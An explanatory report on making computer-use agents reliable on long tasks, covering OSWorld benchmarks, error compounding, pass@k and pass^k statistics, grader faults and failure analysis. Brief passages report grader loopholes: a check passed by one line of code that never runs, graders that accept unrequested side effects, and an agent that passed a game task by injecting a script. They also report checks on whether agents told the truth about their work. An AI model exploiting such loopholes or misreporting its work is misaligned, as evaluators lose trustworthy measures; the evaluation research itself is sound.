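# Making computer-use agents more reliable on long tasks: reinforcement learning, inference-time search and other methods

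## How a computer-use agent works and why length makes tasks harder

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out a request by operating software much as a person would. It looks at the screen, moves the mouse, types, and sometimes writes and runs code. Its main component is a language model that can also take in images. Products such as Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex browse the web, manage files and work in desktop applications for their users.

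By mid-2026 the best agents completed most desktop tasks that take a person a minute or two, but they were less reliable on work that takes a person an hour or more. An agent can get hundreds of actions right and still produce a wrong result because it misread one number near the start. Researchers have tried to fix this by training models on their own scored attempts (reinforcement learning), by running or exploring several attempts and keeping the best, and by improving the software around the model.

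### An expense claim in 493 steps

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) follows an agent through one long office task. A researcher who has attended a conference and given a talk at Stanford wants the agent to file the travel claim. The receipts are in the researcher's mailbox, the bank account shows the charges, and an earlier claim contains the researcher's personal details. The employer's reimbursement policy is already open in a word processor.

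The agent works in a loop. Its model receives a screenshot, reasons about what to do next and issues an action, such as a click at particular screen coordinates. The harness, the software around the model, carries out the action, pauses (three seconds in these experiments) and takes a new screenshot. Each pass through the loop is one step, and this claim took 493 steps across five applications.

By step 9 the agent had scrolled to the account codes in the policy document (10120 for conference airfare, 10148 for subsistence). It then turned to the mailbox, where at step 102 it opened an Airbnb receipt that lists $1,846.00 for the nights, $260.61 for service, $247.38 in tax and a total of $2,353.99. Only the total belongs in the claim. No email contains the user's employee number, so at step 139 the agent looked it up in the old claim. At step 249 it filtered the bank record to travel charges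 and compared them with the receipts. At step 274 it ran a Python script that assembled three documents of supporting evidence. At step 290 it was filling in the header of the new claim, which it submitted at step 492. The result scored 0.76 out of 1 because a location in the daily allowance was wrong and some images were missing from the attachments.

The task's designers also added two complications. While the agent is working, an email arrives that changes one of the figures, so a plan that was right at the start becomes wrong. The evidence contains an inconsistency that the agent should raise with the user before submitting. A second language model plays the user and answers from a limited set of facts. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a write-up of a talk by Mengqi Yuan, one of the benchmark's lead authors, notes that agents in the original OSWorld were instructed not to ask questions.

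### The loop as a decision process

Researchers usually describe this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step and sees only part of its environment. Its terms apply to the expense claim as follows.

The *state* is everything about the computer that can affect what happens next, including closed files and unread mail. An *observation* is the part of the state the agent receives at one step, normally a screenshot. An *action* is what the agent does in response. The *policy* is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given the history so far. A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt, and the *terminal reward* is a single score given at the end, based on the computer's final state.

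In symbols, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWorld*, write a task as (S, O, A, T, R): the sets of states, observations and actions, a transition function T and a reward function R. At step t the computer is in state sₜ, the agent receives observation oₜ and takes action aₜ, and the next state is

sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ).

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. With g for the user's request, the policy is

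π(aₜ | g, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ),

and an attempt of n steps leaves the trajectory τ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₙ, aₙ), together with whatever reasoning the model wrote along the way. The reward is zero at every step before the last, where it is r = R(sₙ, aₙ), a number from 0 to 1. The attempt ends when the agent declares the task finished or impossible, or when it runs out of steps. Because the policy gives probabilities, two attempts from the same starting state can go differently.

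The policy depends on the whole history because the current screen rarely shows everything the agent needs. When the agent filled in the form at step 290, it needed the account codes it had read at step 9. In their 2024 experiments, Xie and colleagues gave the models only the three most recent observations and actions. That was workable for short tasks with a limit of 15 steps, but an agent with so short a window would have to write the codes down or go back for them.

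The email that arrives midway still fits the model if the state includes messages waiting for delivery. A pop-up that drifts across the screen fits less well, because the state changes while the agent is reasoning, without any action. A click that was correct for the screenshot can then be wrong by the time the agent makes it. In the talk that Snorkel AI wrote up, Yuan compared present agents to a person who closes their eyes to think and opens them to act.

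In OSWorld 2.0 the reward is a weighted sum over checkpoints:

r = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₘcₘ,

where cᵢ is 1 if the final state meets checkpoint i and 0 if it does not, and the weights add up to 1. The average task has about 27 checkpoints. The *partial score* is the average of r over all tasks. *Binary completion* is the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes, so the expense claim adds 0.76 to the sum behind the partial score and nothing to binary completion. Neither measure shows which of the 493 steps went wrong, and that makes training from such rewards hard.

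### The OSWorld benchmarks

Much of the evidence on computer-use agents comes from a family of benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring) built by XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong and its collaborators. The first, OSWorld, appeared in April 2024 with 369 tasks on the Ubuntu operating system, in ordinary programs such as a browser, a spreadsheet and an image editor. Students who had not seen the tasks before took a median of 112 seconds per task and got about 72% right, while the best model at the time got 12%.

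Most of these tasks are short. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the benchmark task by task, cites an analysis in which the median task needs six basic actions, such as a click or a text entry. One six-action task is to fill the background of an open image with green. Only about 5% of tasks need more than 50 actions. Epoch AI also found that about 15% of the tasks need only a text terminal, and scripts can replace much of the clicking in another 30%. A high OSWorld score is therefore weaker evidence of skill with a graphical interface than it looks.

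The scoring needed repair as well. Some tasks relied on websites that had changed, and some scoring programs rejected valid but unanticipated solutions. In July 2025 the lab released a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes about two months of work by some ten people on more than 300 reported problems. They mostly changed the scoring programs rather than the tasks, to keep scores as comparable as possible. Epoch AI estimated that about 10% of tasks in a later version still had serious errors, and noted that the instructions kept changing after the 2025 release. On its project page, *OSWorld*, XLANG Lab also lets evaluators leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive, which is why some results cover 361 tasks.

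OSWorld 2.0, from June 2026, is a separate and much harder set of 108 workflows. A skilled person takes a median of about 1.6 hours per workflow, compared with about two minutes per task in the original OSWorld. The benchmark uses self-hosted copies of 31 web services, so the sites cannot change between runs. The best agent Yuan and colleagues tested completed 20.6% of the workflows. Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results, now lists 41.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, although Anthropic modified some tasks and the grading for that run.

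### The arithmetic of many steps

A calculation shows why length alone could make a task much harder. Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. The agent's chance of completing the task is then pⁿ.

| Reliability per step | 6 steps | 30 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94% | 74% | 5% |
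| 99.77% | 99% | 93% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 74% |
| 99.965% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes about 74% of 30-step tasks but only about 5% of 300-step tasks. To complete half of the 300-step tasks, it needs to get about 99.77% of steps right, which is one error in 433 steps. If p is the chance of getting a step right and n is the number of steps, the chance of completing the task is pⁿ. When the error rate ε = 1 − p is small, pⁿ is close to exp(−nε), so the chance of success depends almost entirely on the product nε. A task ten times as long therefore requires an error rate about ten times lower for the same chance of success.

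Published scores allow a rough check of the formula. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model from the first half of 2026, completes 83.5% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, where agents average about 30 steps. By the formula, that corresponds to a 99.4% success rate per step. On OSWorld 2.0, the same model averaged 190 steps when it took one action at a time, for which the formula predicts 32% completion. Yuan and colleagues measured 18.5%. The two sets of tasks differ in many ways besides length, so the comparison cannot isolate a cause, but it suggests that the steps of a long workflow are harder as well as more numerous.

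### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

The chance that every step goes right is the product of each step's chance of going right given that all earlier steps did, whether or not the steps are independent. The doubtful assumptions are that this chance is the same at every step and on every task, and that any mistake makes the whole task fail.

An agent's reliability probably varies from step to step within a task. Opening the mailbox is easy, but noticing that two records disagree and that the user should resolve the discrepancy is hard. If an agent gets that step right half the time, it can complete at most 50% of such tasks, even if it does every other step perfectly. A late step can also be harder because the agent needs a figure it read hundreds of steps earlier.

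Reliability also varies between tasks, which can greatly change the overall completion rate. For example, an agent that gets 99% of steps right on average might make no errors on half its tasks and get 98% of steps right on the other half. If each task takes 300 steps, it completes the easy half and almost none of the hard half, or about 50% altogether. If it were 99% reliable on every task, it would complete only about 5%. The average error rate per step is therefore a poor guide to completion unless we also know how the errors cluster.

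Errors also cause other errors. If the agent mistakes the nightly charge on the Airbnb receipt for the total, the comparison with the bank record, the expense line and the supporting document can all be wrong too. Dividing the work among several agents does not necessarily stop this. In *OS-Marathon*, Wu, Barretto, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied long repetitive workflows and added an orchestrator, a component that assigns each repetition as its own subtask, but errors still accumulated and passed from one agent to the next.

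Against this, plenty of mistakes cost nothing. The scoring programs examine only the final state, so scrolling too far or opening the wrong email does no harm beyond the wasted steps. A mistake in the form itself matters only if it is still there at submission. Suppose that the agent finds and repairs a share c of its harmful errors in time. The chance of completion becomes

(1 − ε(1 − c))ⁿ,

and an agent with a 1% error rate can reach 50% over 300 steps by repairing about 77% of its errors. Present agents seem to put little work into this: in OSWorld 2.0, recovery and repair took up less than 7% of their effort.

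### Four ways to complete more tasks

The last formula contains three quantities that a developer can try to change, and repeating the task adds one more.

**Fewer errors.** Halving the error rate from 1% to 0.5% raises completion over 300 steps from 5% to 22%.

**Fewer steps.** Halving the number of steps has almost the same effect, if the remaining steps are no harder. In the expense claim, one script replaced what might have been many steps of pasting images into documents. Packing several actions into one step is less certain to help. When Yuan and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.8 do this, its average number of steps fell from 190 to 103, but it took more than twice as many individual actions and completed about two more tasks out of 108. An agent that acts several times between screenshots also has fewer chances to notice that something has gone wrong.

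Repairing half of all harmful errors has the same effect in the formula as making half as many. In practice, the agent has to notice an error before taking an irreversible action, such as submitting the claim.

If an agent has a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds (written pass@10) is about 40%. For the agent that is strong on half the tasks and weak on the rest, ten attempts raise its success rate only from 50% to 51%, because it keeps failing on the same tasks. Someone or something must also identify the successful attempt, and each attempt needs its own copy of the computer so that the agent doesn't file ten expense claims in the real system.

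Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the model during training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example trajectories, while reinforcement learning needs practice tasks whose outcomes a program can check. Other methods act at run time and can leave the model unchanged. They include choosing among finished attempts, searching among possible actions, keeping a record of the task's state outside the model, asking the user, and checking the result before submission. A developer who only rents access to a model is often limited to run-time methods and pays for them again on every task.

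## Measuring reliability over repeated runs

To measure an agent's reliability, testers have to run it on each task several times and count how often it succeeds. Most published scores come from one run per task. They estimate the agent's average success rate across tasks, but they don't show whether an agent that files an expense claim correctly once would file an identical claim correctly again.

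### Setting up the test

The tester first keeps everything except the agent's behaviour constant: the tasks, the state of the computer at the start of each, the model and its settings, the harness, the step budget and the grading program. The agent then attempts each task n times, always from a fresh copy of the starting state. *LegacyWorld* (2026), a benchmark built on legacy software, similarly gives every run a new virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) and 900 seconds, but it counts only one run per task.

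Some runs fail because the virtual machine dies or the model's provider has an outage, and testers disagree about what to do with them. LegacyWorld's testers repeated or dropped these runs. *RSIAgent* (2026) counts an OSWorld 2.0 task as zero if its setup failed. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) excludes runs whose records show exhausted credit, a dead machine or no tool calls. Excluding them makes sense if the aim is to measure the agent, though to a user a crash is a failure whatever caused it. Testers who exclude runs should write the rule down before seeing any scores and report how many runs it removed.

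Two runs can differ even when each starts from a fresh copy of the desktop. In *GUI-HARVEST*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) reset the same desktop twice, a minute apart, and the first screenshots differed. Clocks, notifications and the timing of screen drawing vary, and a small difference can change the agent's next click. In one pair of runs, the agent took the same first four steps, diverged at the fifth and received opposite scores. Over three runs of 361 OSWorld-Verified tasks, 11.8% to 20.4% of tasks, depending on the model, received a zero in at least one run and a positive score in another.

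Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, but setting it to zero does not remove the variation between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran six coding-agent configurations ten times each. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, with standard deviations above 1.5 points even at temperature zero.

An agent's average score can stay the same across runs even when its results on many individual tasks change. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini scored 52.5% in both of its runs, but 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome between them.

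### pass@k and pass^k

pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If the agent succeeded in c of its n runs on a task, the usual estimators are

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and equals zero when b is larger than a. Both formulas treat the k attempts as a random draw from the n recorded runs, so k cannot exceed n. There are C(n, k) possible draws, of which C(n−c, k) contain only failures and C(c, k) only successes. The tester works out each value task by task and then averages over the tasks. The first estimator comes from work by Chen and colleagues in 2021 on models that write code, and the second from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark by Yao and colleagues for agents that talk to users.

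If an agent completes a task in two of three runs and k = 2, there are three possible pairs of runs. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 = 1 − 0/3 = 1. Only one pair consists of two successes, so pass^2 = 1/3. Squaring the success rate gives 4/9 instead, and with few runs this shortcut overestimates pass^2 on average.

When k = 1, both formulas reduce to the ordinary success rate, which measures capability. When k = n, pass^k is the share of tasks the agent solved every time, which measures repeatability. A report needs both measures because agents with the same success rate can differ greatly in repeatability. Suppose two agents each average 60%. One always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, so its pass^3 is 60%. The other solves every task with probability 0.6, so its pass^3 is 0.6³, or 21.6%. The order reverses on pass@3, where the first scores 60%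 and the second 93.6%. A user could safely delegate to the first agent the tasks it always solves, once someone has identified them, but would need to check the second agent's work on every task.

Real agents fall in between. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested Agent S3, a harness for computer use, with OpenAI's GPT-5 on OSWorld. It succeeded at least once in ten runs on about 78% of tasks (pass@10) and in all ten on about 36% (pass^10). On the remaining 42% or so, it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, lists an average success rate of 62.6% over ten runs for the same combination. If the agent had a 62.6% chance of success on every task, it would succeed in all ten runs on fewer than 1% of them, so its successes are fairly concentrated in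 certain tasks.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also ran other models three times per task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 70.2% on pass^1 to 61.2% on pass^3, and Kimi 2.5 fell from 50.8% to 35.7%. The researchers traced part of the unreliability to ambiguous instructions, which an agent can read differently on each run.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures whether an agent takes similar paths and uses similar resources on each run, as well as whether it succeeds consistently. Consistent resource use matters because an agent that always finishes is still hard to budget for if it costs three times as much on some days.

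A few successful runs are weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent that succeeds ten times out of ten could still have a true failure rate as high as about 26%, at the 95% confidence level. To show that it fails less than 1% of the time on a given task, a tester would need about 300 runs without a failure. Repeating long tasks is expensive. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt in its best configuration, so ten runs of all 108 workflows would cost about $78,000. The expense is probably one reason single runs are so common.

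### Comparing two versions of an agent

To find out whether a change to an agent helped, a developer can run the old and new versions on the same tasks and compare the results task by task, so that differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use two paired tests of this kind. The table below shows invented results for 100 tasks, with each version run three times per task. Each cell gives a number of tasks.

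| Invented data | New: 0 of 3 | New: 1 of 3 | New: 2 of 3 | New: 3 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Old: 0 of 3** | 20 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| **Old: 1 of 3** | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| **Old: 2 of 3** | 1 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| **Old: 3 of 3** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 38 |

McNemar's test considers only whether a version solved a task every time. The new version gained 12 such tasks (the last column, above the bottom row) and lost 4 (the bottom row, left of the last column), so pass^3 rose from 42% to 50%. With g tasks gained and l lost, the test statistic is

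χ² = (g − l)² / (g + l) = (12 − 4)² / 16 = 4.0.

This gives a p-value of 0.046. The p-value is the chance of a split at least this uneven if the change made no real difference, and researchers commonly require it to be below 0.05. But the formula is an approximation, and it is less accurate with only 16 changed tasks. The exact calculation, which treats each of the 16 tasks as a fair coin flip, gives 0.077, which is too high to conclude yet that the new version is more repeatable.

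The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses the success counts themselves, so it also registers a task that went from one success to two. The developer takes the change on each task, drops the tasks that did not change, ranks the others by the size of the change and adds up the ranks of those that improved. Here 32 tasks changed, 25 of them by one success (average rank 13) and 7 by two (average rank 29). Of these, 18 improved by one and 5 by two, so

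W = 18 × 13 + 5 × 29 = 379.

If there were no real difference between the versions, W would be around 264, and the p-value is about 0.02. So there is fair evidence that the new version succeeds more often (64.3% of runs against 58.7%), and weaker evidence that it solves more tasks dependably. The developer should also look at the four tasks that the old version always solved and the new one does not, because someone may have been relying on them.

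### The error in a single run

If a benchmark's N tasks are a random sample from some wider class of work, and the agent completes a share p of them in one run, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p) / N).

The best result in the OSWorld 2.0 paper is 20.6% on 108 tasks. The formula gives a standard error of 3.9 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 14% to 29%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 18.2%, which is well inside that interval and two or three tasks below the best result.

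That error has two parts: which tasks the designers happened to choose, and how lucky the agent was on the day. Write pᵢ for the agent's chance on task i. With n runs of every task, the squared standard error is

Var(pᵢ) / N + mean[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] / (nN).

More runs shrink only the second term. That term is zero for the agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks, so repeating the test doesn't reduce the error. For the agent with a 0.6 chance on every task, the first term is zero, and chance accounts for the entire standard error of 4.7 points on a single run of 108 tasks. Yang and colleagues estimated the error due to chance for one model, Qwen3-VL-32B, at 1.61 points for a single run of 361 tasks and 0.93 points for the average of three runs. With the same noise per task, the error due to chance on one run of 108 tasks would be about 2.9 points.

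Both terms matter for estimating how an agent would do on office work in general. For comparing two versions on exactly these tasks, only the luck matters, but even that takes many runs to average out. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that, for coding agents on 500 tasks, the power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues calls for about 9 runs to detect a 2-point improvement and about 36 to detect a 1-point one. With 108 equally noisy tasks, detecting a 2-point improvement would take more than 40 runs. One run of each version is therefore very weak evidence of a 2-point gain on OSWorld 2.0.

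Leaderboards make variation between runs easy to miss. Most entries in Yutori's copy of the OSWorld-Verified results come from a single run, and their standard deviation is listed as 0.0 because nobody repeated the test. The 0.0 is therefore not evidence that an agent is stable.

### When the grader is wrong

Repeating runs does not correct a faulty grader's errors. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, checked 150 public trajectories that five benchmarks had scored as failures: 57 from OSWorld-Verified, 24 from WorkArena, and 23 each from WebArena, VisualWebArena and AssistantBench. Two language models from different companies independently read every trajectory, including its screenshots, and judged whether the agent had really failed. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the cases without seeing the models' answers: all 74 on which the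 models disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure, and 30 on which they agreed.

They concluded that 23 of the 150 verdicts (15.3%, with a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22.0%) were wrong. In 16 cases the grader had rejected valid work by the agent, and in the other 7 the task itself was broken. One OSWorld task concerned the battery percentage on a virtual machine that has no battery data, and in some AssistantBench tasks the agent encountered search engines that didn't work or tests meant to block bots. Another 5 cases were unclear. The error rate was 17.5% for OSWorld and 21.7% for WebArena, while none of the 24 WorkArena verdicts were wrong, but these samples are too small to support firm conclusions about any one benchmark.

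The judgments are themselves uncertain. On the 104 cases that everyone labelled, the different models and groups called between 7.7% and 20.2% of the verdicts wrong. Without screenshots, one model found 8 wrongly rejected solutions instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

The 15.3% is a share of failures, not of all tasks. If an agent scores 80% and 14% of its recorded failures were valid work that the grader rejected (the OSWorld figure), the corrected score is 82.8%, before any correction for wrong passes. The share should grow as agents improve, because they will fail fewer tasks overall but still fail the broken ones. A grader that accepts only one of two valid methods also makes an agent that alternates between them look unreliable across repeated runs, even though its user would be happy with every result.

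Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so they could not find invalid work that had passed. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, tested two benchmarks for this problem by adding one unrequested change to correct solutions. WorkArena's tasks involve filling in forms on ServiceNow, a business platform. When called once after submission, its grader passed all 36 runs that also filled in an extra field. AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, passed runs that sent the same payment request twice. Abrich also planted omissions and wrong values, but these produced no confirmed false passes, so both graders seem better at checking that the requested work happened than at checking that nothing else did.

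Other graders miss errors in the work itself. *Veritas* (2026) reports an audit of 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. In the audit, 27 graders accepted a wrong result or rejected a correct one, and most of the faults made the grader too lenient. The grader for one statistical task searches the agent's script for certain text patterns, and a single line of code that never runs is enough to pass.

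Sediqin and colleagues combined several such checks with repeated runs on 108 tasks from the same benchmark. They checked whether the grader would give the same verdict again, whether the agent had actually computed its answer, whether the agent had reported its work truthfully, and whether the result held over five runs. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes met all four conditions.

### Scores that do not measure the same thing

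Two correct scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable, because test settings such as the step limit can differ. On OSWorld-Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with at most 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100.

Agents' tools also differ between results. The top entry in Yutori's August 2026 copy scored 90.2% and could write and run code as a separate kind of action, while the best entry without that ability scored 86.0%. In *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), the agent used shell commands as well as the mouse and keyboard on OSWorld 2.0, whereas the official baselines mostly used the graphical interface alone. The RSIAgent results also cover a different set of tasks, an 82-task offline subset of OSWorld 2.0, so they aren't directly comparable with scores on all 108.

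Some entries also use several attempts per task. The leaderboard lists Agent S3 with GPT-5 at both 62.6% and 69.9%. For the higher score, the system attempted each task ten times and a model chose which attempt to submit. This method is legitimate, but a user who runs the agent once should expect the lower score.

pass@k figures can mislead in the same way. Gupta, Wolters and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoWeb*, report 60.5% pass@4 for their web agent on the Online-Mind2Web benchmark, against 35.3% for a single attempt. On part of *DeskCraft* (2026), a benchmark of professional desktop work, Kimi K2.6 rose from 28.7% with one attempt to 45.6% on pass@6, while its pass^k fell as k grew. More attempts always push pass@k up, or at least never down, so the figure means little without its k.

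Partial scores perhaps cause the largest misreadings. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of workflows, but its partial score was 49.5%, which a reader could easily mistake for the share of workflows completed. The two measures can also rank agents in opposite orders. Claude Opus 4.7, when allowed several actions per step, had a slightly lower partial score than GPT-5.5 (48.9%) but completed more workflows (18.2%). When limited to one action per step, Claude Opus 4.7 had nearly the same partial score (49.1%) but completed only 13.9% of workflows.

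## Where agents fail on tasks of several hundred steps

A completion rate shows how often an agent fails but not why, and different failures need different remedies. An agent that forgot an account code it read 280 steps earlier needs a better record of the task, while one that guessed an amount instead of asking the user needs to learn when to ask. So before choosing a remedy, a developer has to read failed trajectories and look for the earliest mistake that made the final result wrong. Yuan and colleagues did this on a large scale for OSWorld 2.0.

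### What the agents had to do

Yuan and colleagues wanted tasks that are long because their parts depend on each other, so they rejected workflows that were long only because they repeated steps or combined unrelated jobs. A small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks, and two people then worked through each task from start to finish to check that it was solvable. About 65% of the tasks need at least two applications.

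In ten of the tasks, emails or chat messages arrive while the agent is working and change the requirements. In six, the agent has to notice that something is missing or wrong and ask the user, who is simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Programs check most of the final state. A model grades the checkpoints that require judgment, such as whether an edited image meets the request. These checkpoints account for 11.5% of the total score. Separate safety checks look for side effects such as leaked passwords.

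The researchers tested limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps. These are the June 2026 results at 500 steps, with each model at the highest reasoning setting tested. The last column is the cost of an attempt divided by the completion rate.

| Model | Actions per step | Binary completion | Partial score | Cost per attempt | Cost per completed workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 | about $350 |
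| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 | about $180 |
| GPT-5.5 | Several | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 | about $200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 49.3% | $76.10 | about $410 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% | $35.80 | about $260 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 | about $270 |
| MiniMax M3 | One | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 | about $50 |
| Kimi 2.6 | One | 4.6% | 22.1% | $6.60 | about $140 |
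| Qwen 3.7-Plus | One | 2.8% | 21.5% | $3.80 | about $140 |

MiniMax M3 costs only $50 per completed workflow, but it succeeds in about one of every 22 attempts, and its user would have to find the one that succeeded.

More steps did not help GPT-5.5, which completed about 14% of workflows at all three step limits. A lack of steps or time substantially hurt only one of its 108 runs, compared with 26 of Claude Opus 4.7's. A larger budget is therefore reasonable to try with Opus 4.7, but would probably not help GPT-5.5.

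### Scores since June

Newer models do better, though most of the published figures are partial scores. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports partial scores of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These cover only the subset of OSWorld 2.0 that works without internet access, in a later release of the benchmark. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol about 75.

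The best partial score in June was 54.8%, so agents have probably improved, even allowing for the different task set. It is harder to tell how many more workflows the new models complete, because agents with similar partial scores can have quite different completion rates. Claude Fable 5.1's 41.7% doesn't resolve this, because it comes from a modified version of the test. OpenAI used the official settings for the Claude scores in its comparison. Epoch AI charts binary completion and keeps the partial scores in its data export, which makes the two harder to confuse.

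Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) relays OpenAI's comparison of the leading models of November 2026 on Agents' Last Exam, the benchmark of professional work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 above Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6 Astra had scored 59.3% in September, so GPT-6.2 Astra would be at roughly 64.5% and Fable 5.2 at roughly 59%. The figure for Fable 5.2 leaves out nine tasks on which a fallback model took over. The comparison is also weaker evidence about computer use, since only 34% of the benchmark's public tasks name graphical software as the main tool.

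*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including these two, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### Is length the problem?

Two annotators estimated how long each OSWorld 2.0 task would take a skilled person, and Yuan and colleagues compared completion across five groups of tasks.

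| Estimated human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45–90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90–137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137–163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| 163–360 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the bottom row come from only 17 tasks, so they don't rule out occasional success. An agent that completed 16% of such tasks on average would still have about a 5% chance of failing all 17. GPT-5.5 completed 6 of the 25 shortest tasks and none of the 17 longest, and Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of 0.07 for that difference. Splitting all the tasks at 137 minutes gives 14 of 70 shorter tasks completed against 1 of 38 longer ones, with a p-value of 0.02, but one would think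 to use that cutoff only after seeing the results. Long tasks probably are harder for these agents, but there are too few data to show at what length completion reaches zero.

The decline is also less steep than the simple formula pⁿ predicts. Every task in the 90–137 minute group takes at least twice as long as every task in the shortest group. If harmful errors came at a constant rate per minute of human work, GPT-5.5 should have completed at most 0.24², or about 6%, of the longer group. It completed 17%, though that is only 4 of 24 tasks, and the number of steps an agent takes doesn't grow in proportion to human time. Still, the result fits the idea that some tasks suit an agent better than others for reasons partly unrelated to length.

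Some short tasks are hard too. Of the tasks that take a person less than 30 minutes, only 11% were easy for the agents (an average partial score above 0.7) and 44% were hard (below 0.3). These figures are rough, because the group may have had only nine tasks (one easy and four hard would give the same percentages). Yuan and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the need for quick reactions to a changing screen or visual checks of edited media.

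Long workflows also tend to contain more sources to reconcile and more items to track, so comparing different tasks cannot isolate the effect of length. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, instead made longer versions of the same tasks. They define a task's intrinsic horizon, H\*, as the smallest number of useful actions with which a perfect agent could complete it. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has an H\* of 8, however many clicks a real agent wastes. One way to lengthen a task is to insert steps that even a perfect agent could not skip, such as permission checks. Another is to join s separate tasks together, which gives

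H\* = H₁\* + H₂\* + … + Hₛ\* + ε,

where ε is the number of extra actions needed to switch between the tasks and keep track of them.

Wang and colleagues collected more than 3,100 trajectories from GPT-5 variants and Claude models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Performance fell as tasks grew longer in all four domains, but the length at which it fell varied widely. A robot agent that reliably made a single move could fail completely at three in sequence, while web agents handled the same number of steps well. On longer tasks, planning errors and memory failures, such as forgetting a constraint, became the main causes of failure. The added steps also introduce new conditions and branches, so even this design doesn't completely isolate the effect of the number of steps.

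A model judge classified the causes of failure using seven categories that can overlap: undetected changes in the environment, misread instructions, false assumptions, planning errors, accumulated earlier errors, limited memory and forgotten constraints. On a test set of 40 trajectories, its agreement with human labels had a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The human annotators often disagreed with each other about why the same trajectory failed, with a kappa of only 0.61.

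### Handled, blocked or untested

An agent can fail a task containing a certain difficulty without that difficulty being the reason. Yuan and colleagues therefore tagged each task with the difficulties it contains, from a list of ten, and examined the trajectories of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3. For each difficulty in each trajectory, they chose one of three labels:

- **Handled:** the agent reached the difficulty and dealt with it.
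- **Blocked:** the agent reached it and failed because of it.
- **Untested:** the agent never reached it, failed for an unrelated reason or found a way around it.

Scores alone would have been misleading. GPT-5.5 completed half of the six tasks in which the screen keeps changing, far above its overall rate. But it passed one of them, a browser game about a running dinosaur, by injecting a script that read the game's pixels and generated the key presses. The label is "untested" because the run doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 can react to a moving screen through screenshots. A score can also understate an agent's performance, as when Claude Opus 4.7 handled the missing evidence in a visa task correctly but lost its remaining credit to a fault in the grader.

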